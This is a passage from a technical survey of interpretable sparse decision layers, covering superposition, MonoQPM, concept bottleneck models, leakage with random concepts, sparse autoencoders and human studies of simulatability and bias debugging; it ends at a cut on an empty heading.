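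The elastic net penalizes these two descriptions differently. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1.41 for the original neurons and 1 for the turned axes, while the squares add up to 1 in both cases. The absolute-value part of the penalty, which produces exact zeros, therefore depends on the choice of axes. It is smaller for classes that need few neurons, but those classes do not necessarily need few concepts.

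Sparsity alone is also easy to achieve with a suitable R. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the rows of W can serve as the first 1,000 rows of R if no row of W is a weighted sum of the others. The first 1,000 new features are then the class scores, apart from the constants. Each class has exactly one nonzero weight and accuracy is unchanged, but the layer does not help explain the predictions.

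Training might line concepts up with individual neurons rather than with other directions in the feature space, because many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each neuron separately. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people understand single units and concluded that studying them is not entirely misguided, although concepts could still be spread over several units. Larger models, more training data, and different architectures or training methods did not make the units easier to understand, so newer networks won't necessarily give sparse layers more readable features.

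### Superposition and polysemantic features

In the duck example, turning the axes separates the concepts completely because there are as many neurons as concepts. This fails if the network uses *superposition*, which means that it encodes more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions across many neurons.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts that point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. A class that depends on the second concept would have the weights −0.5 and 0.87. If a photo contains only the first concept, at strength 2, the neurons have the values 2 and 0, and the class gets a score of −1 instead of 0. This error is called *interference*. It does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together and the network has other evidence.

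Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. In this example, the first neuron responds to all three concepts. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if it responds to both webbed feet and car headlights and no other neuron responds to either.

Superposition and polysemantic features cause different problems for a short list of features. With superposition, the meaning lies in the combination of neurons, so someone reading the list one feature at a time can miss it. The layer also has to use several neurons for one concept, or lose accuracy if it can't include them. With polysemantic features alone, the list can stay short, but its entries are ambiguous. If the list for "gull" includes a feature that responds to either webbed feet or headlights, the reader can guess that webbed feet are the relevant meaning, but the feature's value doesn't show which of the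 two is in the photo.

### What a binary layer rules out

Norrenbrock and colleagues argue in *MonoQPM* that QPM's binary layer, whose weights are 0 or 1, prevents superposition in the final features. In the example with three concepts, recovering a concept requires weights such as −0.5 and 0.87, which a layer that only adds features cannot apply. Each feature counts in full or not at all, so training has to make it useful on its own.

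The argument seems right for codes that need negative or finely tuned weights, but it does not cover every code. In the duck example, the two weights are equal and positive, so a binary layer can add the two neurons just as well. *MonoQPM* treats the absence of superposition as a consequence of the design, whereas the earlier *QPM* says only that the binary layer "likely prohibits" superposition.

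The layer does not prevent features from being polysemantic. Suppose one feature responds to both white seabirds and sparrows. On a photo of a gull, it adds 3 points to the sparrow's score. If the gull's total score is 15 and the sparrow gets no other points, the sparrow's probability is only about 0.0006% of the gull's, so training does almost nothing to correct the error.

The error would matter if the two classes shared most of their features. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore suspect that QPM's features have one meaning among similar classes but several across the whole dataset. For example, among Bronzed and Shiny Cowbirds, a red eye raises the Bronzed Cowbird's red-eye feature by almost four times its mean value. Across all 200 species, the feature is much less sensitive to red eyes because it also detects other things. They present this as anecdotal evidence. If the pattern holds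 more widely, QPM's comparisons of similar birds are easier to trust than names meant to describe its features across all species.

### How MonoQPM splits a feature

*MonoQPM* splits the features of a finished QPM into separate concepts without retraining the network. The idea is that different concepts should activate different parts of the earlier layers, even if they end up in the same feature. For each feature, the method works as follows:

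1. Take the training images from the classes that use the feature, leaving out those that the model gets wrong.
2. For each image, go through the grids of numbers that the earlier layers compute and record what fraction of each grid is above zero. Leave out the last layers, which mostly reflect the class.
3. Compress these fractions to one number per image. Principal component analysis keeps the main directions of variation, and linear discriminant analysis then finds the single direction that best separates the classes.
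4. Fit mixtures of one, two, three or more bell curves to these numbers, and choose the best mixture. Each curve represents one concept.
5. Assign each class to the concepts that its images match. With m concepts, the average probability of a match has to be at least 1/(2m).

Step 4 uses the *Bayesian information criterion*, which is

(3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L

for m curves and n images, where L measures how well the curves fit. More curves always allow a better fit, but each adds three parameters, and the first term penalizes them. The method takes the m with the lowest total.

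One feature of a QPM trained on birds splits into two concepts, white seabirds and sparrows. The Parakeet Auklet belongs to both because its average probabilities, 66% and 34%, are above the 25% threshold used for two concepts. On average, the method finds 2.6 concepts per feature on CUB, 2.4 on Stanford Cars and 4.9 on ImageNet. Understanding the full ImageNet model therefore requires interpreting about 250 concepts instead of 50 features, though each concept covers far fewer classes than a feature does.

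The number of concepts is not very precise. With another common criterion, the average on CUB rises from 2.6 to 3.4, and the resulting model performs about equally well. A mixture can also need several curves just because the data don't follow a bell shape, so an extra curve doesn't prove an extra meaning.

To classify a new image, MonoQPM first computes the ordinary QPM scores. For each feature, it finds the highest-scoring class that uses the feature and keeps only the concepts that belong to that class. If the seabird-and-sparrow feature has a value of 3 on a photo of a gull, the 3 points still count for gulls and terns but no longer count for sparrows. The class with the highest score overall never loses any points, so the prediction stays the same.

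MonoQPM's classification errors can carry over into its explanations, because it infers the active concept from the class scores and does not check the new image's activation pattern. If the model mistakes a sparrow for a gull, it will also report the seabird concept. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that future versions could classify the internal activations instead.

### Mixing birds with cars

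Testing whether a split is correct is hard because nobody knows which concepts a network has learned. Norrenbrock and colleagues address this with *CUBCars*, which combines the 200 bird species of CUB with the 196 classes of Stanford Cars. Birds and cars have almost nothing in common except colour, and most car models come in several colours, so a feature used for both birds and cars almost certainly has at least two meanings. QPMs trained on the mixture learn many such features.

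The table shows how often two classes that share a feature or concept come from the same original dataset. The simple baseline groups classes by their weights in the original dense layer and splits each feature once on average.

| Network | QPM | Simple baseline | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62% | 93% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 57% | 80% | 100% |
| Inception-v3 | 56% | 85% | 100% |

MonoQPM separates birds from cars perfectly, without any information about which dataset an image came from. But this is an easy case, because the method uses class labels to find the direction that best separates the classes, and the largest difference between these classes is the one between birds and cars.

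The results on birds alone are less clear. With ResNet-50, MonoQPM's concepts are more coherent than the original features, but no more so than a simple baseline that groups similar classes. The average similarity between species in the same group, based on attributes that people marked in the photos, is 0.70 for both MonoQPM and the baseline, compared with 0.64 for the original features.

### Smaller prediction sets

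Norrenbrock and colleagues' main measure is the size of the prediction sets from conformal prediction. They use *adaptive prediction sets* (APS), which include classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. These sets are sensitive to small errors on many unlikely classes, the kind of error that polysemantic features cause.

Suppose a model gives "gull" a probability of 70% and 30 other classes 1% each. With a threshold of 90%, the set contains gull and 20 others. If removing false activations cuts each of the 30 to 0.5%, gull rises to 85% and the set contains only 10 others, although the model still predicts "gull".

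On ImageNet, MonoQPM's prediction sets are 66% as large as those of the original QPM when both must include the correct class at least 88% of the time. More confident probabilities don't fully explain the improvement. Rescaling QPM's scores makes APS sets smaller only by making those of THR, the threshold method from *CHiQPM*, larger, whereas MonoQPM makes both smaller on CUB.

The next table reports *fuzziness*, roughly the average number of wrong classes in a set over all possible target rates. All models are based on ResNet-50 and use APS.

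| Dataset | Dense | QPM | Simple baseline | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.05 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Stanford Cars | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| CUBCars | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 5.49 | 20.46 | 17.03 | 16.45 |

On the three smaller datasets, MonoQPM does slightly better than the dense network. On ImageNet, its sets still contain three times as many wrong classes. The method also works less well with a Swin Transformer, where it improves APS but makes THR and the model's probabilities slightly worse. Norrenbrock and colleagues think this is because that network doesn't use ReLU.

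The smaller sets are good evidence that QPM's features combine concepts that are better kept apart. But splitting them further does not always help. On CUBCars, the simple baseline works best at about two concepts per feature, which suggests that methods score well by finding real divisions rather than by making as many as possible.

Small prediction sets are weak evidence that people can understand the concepts. The simple baseline uses information about which classes are similar but none about what in an image activates a feature, yet it achieves 86% of MonoQPM's improvement on ImageNet and outperforms MonoQPM on Stanford Cars. A split can therefore be useful for prediction without corresponding to anything a person could see or name.

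Norrenbrock and colleagues deliberately avoid measuring agreement with human concepts, since a network may use concepts that people have no words for. Black and brown might be separate concepts to a network, although a person would describe both as "dark". This is a sensible way to study the network, but it doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. One of the bird features responds to two groups, white water birds and birds that resemble flycatchers. It could be responding to the eyes of all these birds or to something different in each group, and Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the photos. The network's internal activations form two clear clusters, but they don't show what to call each cluster.

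## Sparse layers over named concepts and learned dictionaries

Single neurons are hard to use in a short explanation because they have no names and often respond to unrelated things. A method can instead convert the frozen features into more readable inputs and fit the sparse layer to those. These inputs can be scores for named concepts, such as "webbed feet", or entries in a dictionary learned from the features.

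### Where named concepts come from

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained a network to score concepts using images with a label for every concept. The paper also tried to predict the concepts from the features of ordinary networks after training. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values, compared with 0.72 for the best linear layer fitted to an ordinary network's features.

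Few datasets have concept labels, so later methods mostly start from a frozen network. They compute concept scores g = Pf, where each row of the matrix P holds one concept's weights on the features f. They then compute class scores Wg + b, where W is sparse. The methods differ mainly in how they find P.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) fit a linear classifier to separate 50 images that show a concept from 50 that don't. These images can come from another dataset. The direction c perpendicular to the classifier's boundary becomes the concept's row, and a new image with features f gets the score (c · f)/‖c‖². If there are no such images, CLIP's text encoder can replace them by turning a phrase into a vector that is comparable with CLIP's image features. This only works if the image features also come from CLIP. The phrases come from ConceptNet, a public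 database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

An elastic net then fits the decision layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% with the original model to 52.0% with 170 concepts learned from images, and to 60.0% with 527 phrases. With eight concepts for telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. These counts are totals across all classes, so each class may use fewer concepts.

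Yuksekgonul and colleagues can recover most of the lost accuracy by adding a second linear layer on the raw features, which brings the phrase-based CIFAR-100 model to 69.1%. But the concept weights then explain only part of each class score, and the rest is as hard to interpret as before.

### Concepts from a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the whole process and make it work with any image network:

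1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important visual features, the things often seen around it, and its broader categories.
2. Delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of class names or of other phrases, and concepts that CLIP doesn't find in the training images.
3. Let CLIP score every training image for every remaining concept, and train each row of P so that its scores follow CLIP's.
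4. Drop the concepts that match CLIP's scores poorly on new images, and fit the decision layer with glm-saga.

In step 3, they standardize both lists of scores, cube every number and compute the cosine similarity. Cubing turns a 3 into 27 but leaves a 1 unchanged, so the match depends mostly on images that show the concept clearly. The filter for class names is also important because, without the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" in one model belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car".

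The decision layer has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The table compares its accuracy (in percent) with that of layers on the raw features.

| Dataset | Dense, raw features | Sparse, raw features | Sparse, named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

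Named concepts beat raw features on the first three datasets but do worse on the last two, CUB and ImageNet. For the first three, the features came from a network trained on something else (CLIP, or a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet). For CUB and ImageNet, the network had already learned the same classes. Perhaps training on a task aligns neurons with its classes, so a sparse layer can use them directly, while features from a network trained on something else must first be recombined. The gain on CIFAR-10 can't come from having more inputs to choose from, since 128 concepts replace 1,024 features.

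To check the names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten highest-scoring images for each ImageNet concept and asked them to rate how well the name fitted, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.91, modestly higher than the 3.65 for ordinary ResNet-50 neurons with automatically generated names. The researchers also rated a sample themselves, without knowing which model each neuron came from, and found a similar gap, with averages of 3.66 for the concept neurons and 3.30 for the ordinary ones.

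The vocabulary is also partly arbitrary. When Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a new list of concepts, accuracy on ImageNet barely changed (71.89%), but the explanations of the same images used some different ones.

### Concepts from an object detector

CLIP's scores can be wrong for an individual image, and GPT-3 sometimes suggests concepts that no photograph can show, such as "loud music". Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, therefore replace CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds what a phrase describes in an image. They run the detector on each training image with the phrases that the language model listed for the image's class, and count a concept as present if the detector draws a box for it with a confidence above 0.15. They discard concepts that never get a box, train P to predict the labels, and fit the decision layer with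 glm-saga.

According to CUB's attribute annotations, the detector finds 97% of the concepts present, but about 28% of the concepts it marks as present are absent.

Srivastava and colleagues aim for an average of five concepts per class. They take the layer on the regularization path that comes closest to this average and delete its smallest weights until the average is exactly five. A reader can then see every term in the sum behind a prediction. Showing only the top five concepts of a model that uses more is riskier. When they kept only the five largest weights for each class in a Label-free CBM for CUB, 49% of the predictions changed.

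The two models' explanations also differ in how often they rely on absent concepts. On CUB, 23% of the top five contributions in the Label-free CBM come from the absence of a concept, such as "NOT long, blue-gray wings", compared with 0.6% in VLG-CBM.

### Random concepts can be accurate too

Concept scores can contain information about the class that has nothing to do with their names, a problem known as *leakage*. High accuracy therefore doesn't confirm that the scores mean what their names suggest. In the extreme case, even random scores are enough for high accuracy.

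The earlier way of rewriting a dense layer with an invertible matrix R also works with a table P of random numbers, as long as P has at least as many rows as the network has features (d). With probability 1, P has *full column rank*, which means that none of its columns is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix P⁺ = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀ then exists, and P⁺P is the identity matrix, which leaves every list of features unchanged. For any dense decision layer W,

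Wf = W(P⁺P)f = (WP⁺)(Pf) = (WP⁺)g

With the weights WP⁺, the random scores g therefore reproduce the original class scores exactly. We could name the random scores "webbed feet", "long tail" or anything else without affecting accuracy.

For example, suppose a network has two features and its gull score is 0.8f₁ − 0.4f₂. Someone names f₁ + f₂ "webbed feet" and f₁ − 2f₂ "long tail". The gull score is then 0.4 times "webbed feet" plus 0.4 times "long tail". This explanation looks sensible and reproduces the network's score exactly, even though the names were chosen arbitrarily.

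With fewer random concepts than features, the match is only approximate. For k concepts and a class with weights w, Srivastava and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the best approximation is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The random scores can only reproduce the part of w that lies in the k-dimensional space spanned by the rows of P. On average, that part has k/d of the squared length of w. The error bound therefore falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at k = d.

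### How far a limit helps

The trick depends on WP⁺, which usually has hardly any zeros, so a class that can use only a few of the random scores can't undo the scrambling. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, five scores picked at random from the 2,048 reproduce on average 0.24% of the squared length of w. Choosing the five most useful scores raises this to only about 3%.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing concept models at the same *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the number of features per class when the features are concepts. The table shows percent accuracy at an NEC of five, including for a model with a random P.

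| Dataset and network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

The limit hurts random concepts, but they still do surprisingly well in some rows. In the last row they beat the Label-free CBM by 15 points, although there are also more random scores to select from (512, compared with 211 concepts in the original Label-free CBM for CUB). VLG-CBM beats random concepts by only about 7 points in that row.

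A likely reason is that a network trained on a task packs the images of each class closely together. The average score of a class on a random concept then behaves like a draw from a bell curve. Among 2,048 draws, about 0.27%, or five or six, lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Each class therefore stands out on a few random concepts by chance, and the solver selects them. This would also explain why random concepts do much worse on CUB with CLIP, which was not trained to separate CUB's bird species.

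Random concepts classify more accurately when the limit on concepts per class is higher. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30, they reach 61.97% accuracy on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, 6 points behind the Label-free CBM. The Label-free CBM's 72% accuracy with about 30 concepts per class is therefore weak evidence that its concept names are meaningful.

On ImageNet, neurons are better axes for a sparse layer than random directions, but the same frozen features contain much better axes than neurons. With five inputs per class and frozen ResNet-50 features, accuracy is 41% with random directions and 58% to 62% with raw neurons, depending on how the layer is fitted. VLG-CBM reaches 73%, close to what QPM achieves by retraining the network. These figures come from different papers with slightly different procedures, but the gaps are large.

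### Leakage from the class labels

Some of VLG-CBM's gain may come from a different kind of leakage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that VLG-CBM still leaks because its concept labels depend on the class labels. Suppose the language model lists "yellow head" for three species but omits it for a fourth that also has one. The detector never looks for a yellow head in photos of the fourth species, so every one of those photos is labelled as having no yellow head. A score trained on these labels will partly learn to recognise the three species instead of yellow heads.

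A limit on concepts per class can't prevent this, because a score that detects one class needs only a single weight. The comparison with random concepts doesn't reveal the problem either, because random scores contain no information about the labels. A better test, which CUB's annotations make possible, would check whether the "yellow head" score is high for yellow-headed birds of species whose lists lack the phrase.

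### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A list of concepts can also simply lack what a task needs. Oikarinen and colleagues mention snake species whose patterns are hard to put into words. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this problem by learning its inputs from the features themselves. It rewrites the feature list f as a much longer list z, in which only a few entries are active, and then tries to reconstruct f:

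z = ReLU(Af + a)

f̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction in feature space, and together the columns form the *dictionary*. Training adjusts A, D and the constants a and c to minimize the squared error ‖f − f̂‖², without using class labels. To make most entries zero, it either penalizes their sum or keeps only the largest ones.

The earlier example of superposition shows why this can help. Two neurons encoded three concepts, and a class that depends on the second concept got a score of −1 instead of 0 for a photo with only the first. Suppose the dictionary contains the three concepts' directions and A multiplies the features by the same numbers. For that photo, the products are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0. The class now gets the correct score of 0 and needs one weight instead of two.

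To build a classifier, we compute z for every training example and fit a sparse layer to it, as with raw features. The leakage argument also applies here. If the reconstruction is good, Wf is approximately (WD)z plus a constant, so a layer that can use every entry of z will be about as accurate as the original layer, whatever the entries mean.

Good reconstruction is equally weak evidence that a dictionary's entries are meaningful. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, also trained autoencoders on features from a network with random weights. Some of these autoencoders explained over 90% of the variance in those features, but classifiers using their entries reached an AUC of at most 0.65.

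The entries still need names. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* describes an earlier model, DN-CBM, that gives each entry the phrase whose CLIP embedding is closest to the entry's direction. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal model to summarize the images that most activate each entry. A language model then scores the concepts, and the method drops those that are not visible, don't help to separate classes, or describe the background. This filtering may improve the classifier, but it is unsuitable for checking whether the original network relies on backgrounds.

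### Sparse activations and sparse weights

An autoencoder makes the activations sparse, so few entries are active on any one input, whereas a sparse decision layer has few nonzero weights for any one class. The table shows the difference for a network with 2,048 features, all active, and a dictionary with 10,000 entries, of which 50 are active per image.

| Inputs | Weights per class | Terms for one image and class | Weights to read for a class |
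|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dictionary entries | 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Dictionary entries | 20 | 20 or fewer | 20 |

Sparse activations alone shorten local explanations but not the global explanation of a class. A reader can see why the model classified a particular photo as a gull but can't predict which other photos it will classify as gulls.

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds sparse activations into CLIP's training by expanding its output to 55,296 features and adding a ReLU. In the main model, an average of about 365 features (0.66%) are active. Without any training on ImageNet's labels, this model classifies 77.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary version. It does slightly better on average across six similar benchmarks (75.6% against 75.1%), but is worse at matching images to captions.

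In smaller trial runs, forcing sparsity from the start, with a penalty or a fixed number of active features, gave much lower accuracy than using the ReLU, which lets sparsity develop gradually. But in this kind of classification, the weights for a class are CLIP's embedding of the class's description, so their number isn't limited to what a person could read.

Qin and colleagues also use the original CLIP to measure the similarity between images that activate the same feature. The average is 0.55 to 0.56 for their two models and 0.52 for two autoencoders trained on an existing CLIP. Features that detect a class would also score high, since photos of one class tend to look alike.

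*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) adds class labels to the training of an autoencoder on CLIP's features. It learns a dictionary of 16,384 entries together with a table of links between those entries and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The training rewards the model when the entries active on an image have links to its class. To classify an image, the method averages each class's link strengths over the active entries and picks the class with the highest average.

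Three variants reach 75.0%, 78.9% and 79.9% on ImageNet. A standard autoencoder reaches 76.0% when the links are computed afterwards. Some other autoencoders score only 0.2% this way, probably because the scoring rule is so simple. One of them explains 97% of the variance in CLIP's features, so a fitted linear layer would almost certainly do far better. The main comparison doesn't include a dense layer on the same features, so the loss in accuracy is unclear.

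About 380 entries are active per image. Each entry is linked to 40 classes on average, and each class to about 655 entries, so neither an image nor a class has a short explanation. Training with class labels seems to spread each class over more entries. In one test, Stępień and colleagues remove the entries most important for a class and check whether a classifier for that class suffers more than the others. With 20 entries removed, an ordinary autoencoder scores 0.45 and the main ClasSAE variant 0.08. With 600 removed, the scores are 0.05 and 0.51. Training with class labels therefore makes it easier to remove a class with less effect on the others, but it doesn't make the class's explanation shorter.

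### Ten entries for medical scans

Wesp and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 8,192 entries on frozen features from about 910,000 CT and MRI images. The features came from DINOv3 and from BiomedParse, a network for medical images. With only ten entries, classifiers used to recognise anatomical structures kept 87.8% of the AUC achieved with BiomedParse's full features and 82.4% of that achieved with DINOv3's.

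These percentages overstate how well ten entries perform, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The full features reach AUCs of 0.907 and 0.912, so the percentages correspond to about 0.80 and 0.75 for ten entries, or roughly 73% and 61% of the full features' advantage over guessing. Ten entries still carry much of the information in more than a thousand features.

To test whether the entries have clear meanings, Wesp and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the 100 most promising ones for each network. A second copy of the model saw the same images and tried to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of DINOv3's entries and 70 of BiomedParse's, while guessing would give 20 for each. No doctors took part, and the wrong descriptions came from random other entries, so even a vague description could often be enough to identify the right one.

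### Sparse probing of a language model

The broadest test of dictionary entries as classifier inputs uses text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded its activations on the last token at a middle layer. Classifiers that predict a property from such activations are called *probes*.

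The classifier for each task was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The dictionaries had between 16,000 and a million entries. The competing methods used all the original activations: ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed inputs, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

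Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding dictionary probes to a practitioner's toolkit improves results. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUC, once with dictionary probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test AUCs. With up to 1,024 training examples, a dictionary probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The probes also brought no average improvement when examples were few or one answer was rare, where the researchers had expected them to help. With deliberately wrong training labels, a dictionary probe again did no better than logistic regression.

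Dictionary probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single entry automatically described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. The entry is not active on the French phrase, which a reader would not expect from its description.

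Other descriptions were wrong. An entry that recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Short lists can still expose odd shortcuts. The best single entry for separating human from AI-written text responded mainly to punctuation, which worked because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same shortcut with logistic regression when they looked at the tokens that activated the classifier most.

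Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that an earlier study, which found a small advantage for dictionary probes, used too few datasets and a weak baseline. In their tests, dictionary probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the probes could use each entry's highest value over the whole text, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines had a learned way to combine tokens. Newer types of autoencoder did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

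These results count against using dictionaries to get better classifiers. They are weaker evidence against using dictionaries in sparse decision layers, whose users accept some loss of accuracy in return for a short list of inputs. The relevant comparison for these users is between 16 dictionary entries and 16 raw neurons, which the study doesn't include.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison, using LLaVA-Next, a language model that also accepts images. They computed the difference between the model's average activations for two ImageNet classes. Adding this difference to the activations for an image of one class made the model describe the other. Approximating the difference with only 20 dictionary entries kept most of this effect, while neurons gave a worse approximation. This suggests that a few dictionary entries represent a class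 better than a few neurons do, but the experiment did not measure classification accuracy.

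## What people can predict and debug with a sparse layer

A short list of features justifies some loss of accuracy if it helps people predict what a model will do or find what is wrong with it. Wong and colleagues tested both uses. People who saw five features from a sparse layer could usually tell which of three photos the model scored highest for a class, while people who saw five from a dense layer did about as well as if they had guessed. The debugging results are harder to judge because some were not compared with results from a dense layer. In experiments on other concise models, people often understood the models better but did not reliably catch more of their mistakes.

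### Guessing which photo scores highest

The main experiment measured *simulatability*, which is how well a person shown an explanation can predict the model's output. Wong and colleagues told crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that an AI looks for five patterns to recognize one type of object. They showed the workers a synthesized image of each feature with its weight, rescaled from 0 to 100, but did not name the object. The workers then chose the photo that best matched the patterns. The right answer was the photo to which the model gave the highest probability for the hidden class, whatever the photo showed.

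Wong and colleagues created 2,000 tasks, ten per decision layer for each of 100 random ImageNet classes. For each task, they drew five features at random from those whose weights were more than 5% of the class's largest. They ranked the test images by the model's probability for the class and took one from the top 0.01%, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th. Five workers did each task for $0.04 apiece, and a vote weighted by their confidence decided the answer. Guessing would be right 33.33% of the time.

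| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61% ± 3.09 | 63.02% ± 3.02 |
| Correct photo shows the hidden class | 44.02% ± 5.02 | 72.22% ± 4.74 |
| Correct photo shows another class | 30.64% ± 3.65 | 57.33% ± 4.00 |

The margins match 95% confidence intervals for roughly 1,000 tasks per layer, so the overall result for the dense layer is consistent with guessing. Its features were still somewhat informative, since workers beat chance when the correct photo showed the hidden class.

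The last row is the best evidence that the sparse layer helped people follow the model. Suppose the hidden class is "quill" and the photo with the highest quill score shows a bird's wing. A worker who figures out the class and looks for a quill will not find one. To answer correctly, the worker has to match the photo to the patterns the model uses.

The averages imply that the correct photo showed the hidden class in only about 38% of the tasks. This is oddly low, because the top 0.01% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images is five images, and most of those should show the class. The selection may have differed somewhat from the published description.

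### Five features out of 39, or out of 2,048

In this experiment, five features are about 13% of the 39 that the sparse layer uses per class on average, but only 0.24% of the dense layer's 2,048. The cutoff at 5% of the largest weight removes the weakest features, but a random draw from the rest can still be mostly minor ones. Someone trying to understand a dense layer would start with its largest weights instead.

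Wong and colleagues chose features more fairly for their published pictures, such as those for "quill". If the sparse layer used k features for a class, they drew five from the k highest-weighted features of each layer. They did not use this rule in the experiment, so some of the 27-point gap may come from how they sampled the dense layer.

A fairer draw of features would probably narrow the gap without closing it. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class on the robust network, the dense layer's accuracy fell to 29.0% and the sparse layer's to 45.8%. So even the dense layer's strongest features summarize the model less well than the sparse layer's do. But this test measures accuracy, not how well people would do with the same ten features.

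One could also defend the original design. A dense layer has no short list of features, so a reader with time for only five learns more from a sparse layer. The experiment supports this advantage, but not the stronger claim that individual features in a sparse layer are easier to understand.

The choice of network also limits the result. The features came from the robust ResNet-50. Its synthesized images are easier to read than the standard network's, but its sparse version is much less accurate (57.65% against 72.24%). Wong and colleagues did not run the experiment with the standard network, and workers might have done much worse with it.

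The task was also easier than predicting what a classifier will do in use. The three photos came from well-separated parts of the ranking, and the workers considered only one class, while the model chooses among 1,000. The 63% figure is also the accuracy of a group vote. Suppose five workers were each right half the time, their errors were independent and evenly split between the two wrong photos, and ties were broken at random. Their vote would then be right about 62% of the time. Real workers' errors are probably correlated, so individual accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 63%.

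Separate work provides some evidence that removing parts of a network makes synthesized images more useful. *SPADE* (2023) describes a method that sparsifies a trained network separately for each input. Users asked which image areas had influenced the output answered correctly 69.8% of the time with the method and 56.7% without it. However, the method sparsifies the whole network for one image at a time, so it doesn't give a class a fixed list of features.

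### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

A sparse layer is useful for debugging if it helps people find real faults. The clearest example is Toxic-BERT. Researchers already knew it was biased against comments that mention identity groups, but measuring that bias had required comments labeled for those groups.

Wong and colleagues looked for the same bias in word clouds. In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. In the dense version, they made up 7.5% of the words for the ten features with the largest weights, so a reader of the dense layer could easily have missed the bias.

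Wong and colleagues knew what to look for, so this was a rediscovery. Debiased-BERT is a better test because its developers had trained it to remove the bias. In the sparse version, identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that detect *non*-toxic comments, and were no longer prominent as evidence of toxicity. The training seemed to have reversed the bias instead of removing it.

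To check this, Wong and colleagues took toxic comments that the sparse model had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. This changed the model's answer to "non-toxic" in 74.4% of cases, and the original dense model had the same weakness. The word clouds worked well as a debugging tool here because they suggested a specific fault that a simple experiment could confirm.

The flip rate may overstate the size of the effect. In the paper's three printed examples, the toxicity score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and falls to between 0.45 and 0.49. The elastic net shrinks weights, which tends to pull probabilities towards 0.5, so a small change can be enough to cross that threshold. The paper also has no control with a neutral word. If adding "Tuesday" flipped the prediction for 30% of the comments, the identity word would be responsible for much less than 74.4%.

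### Naming patterns in images

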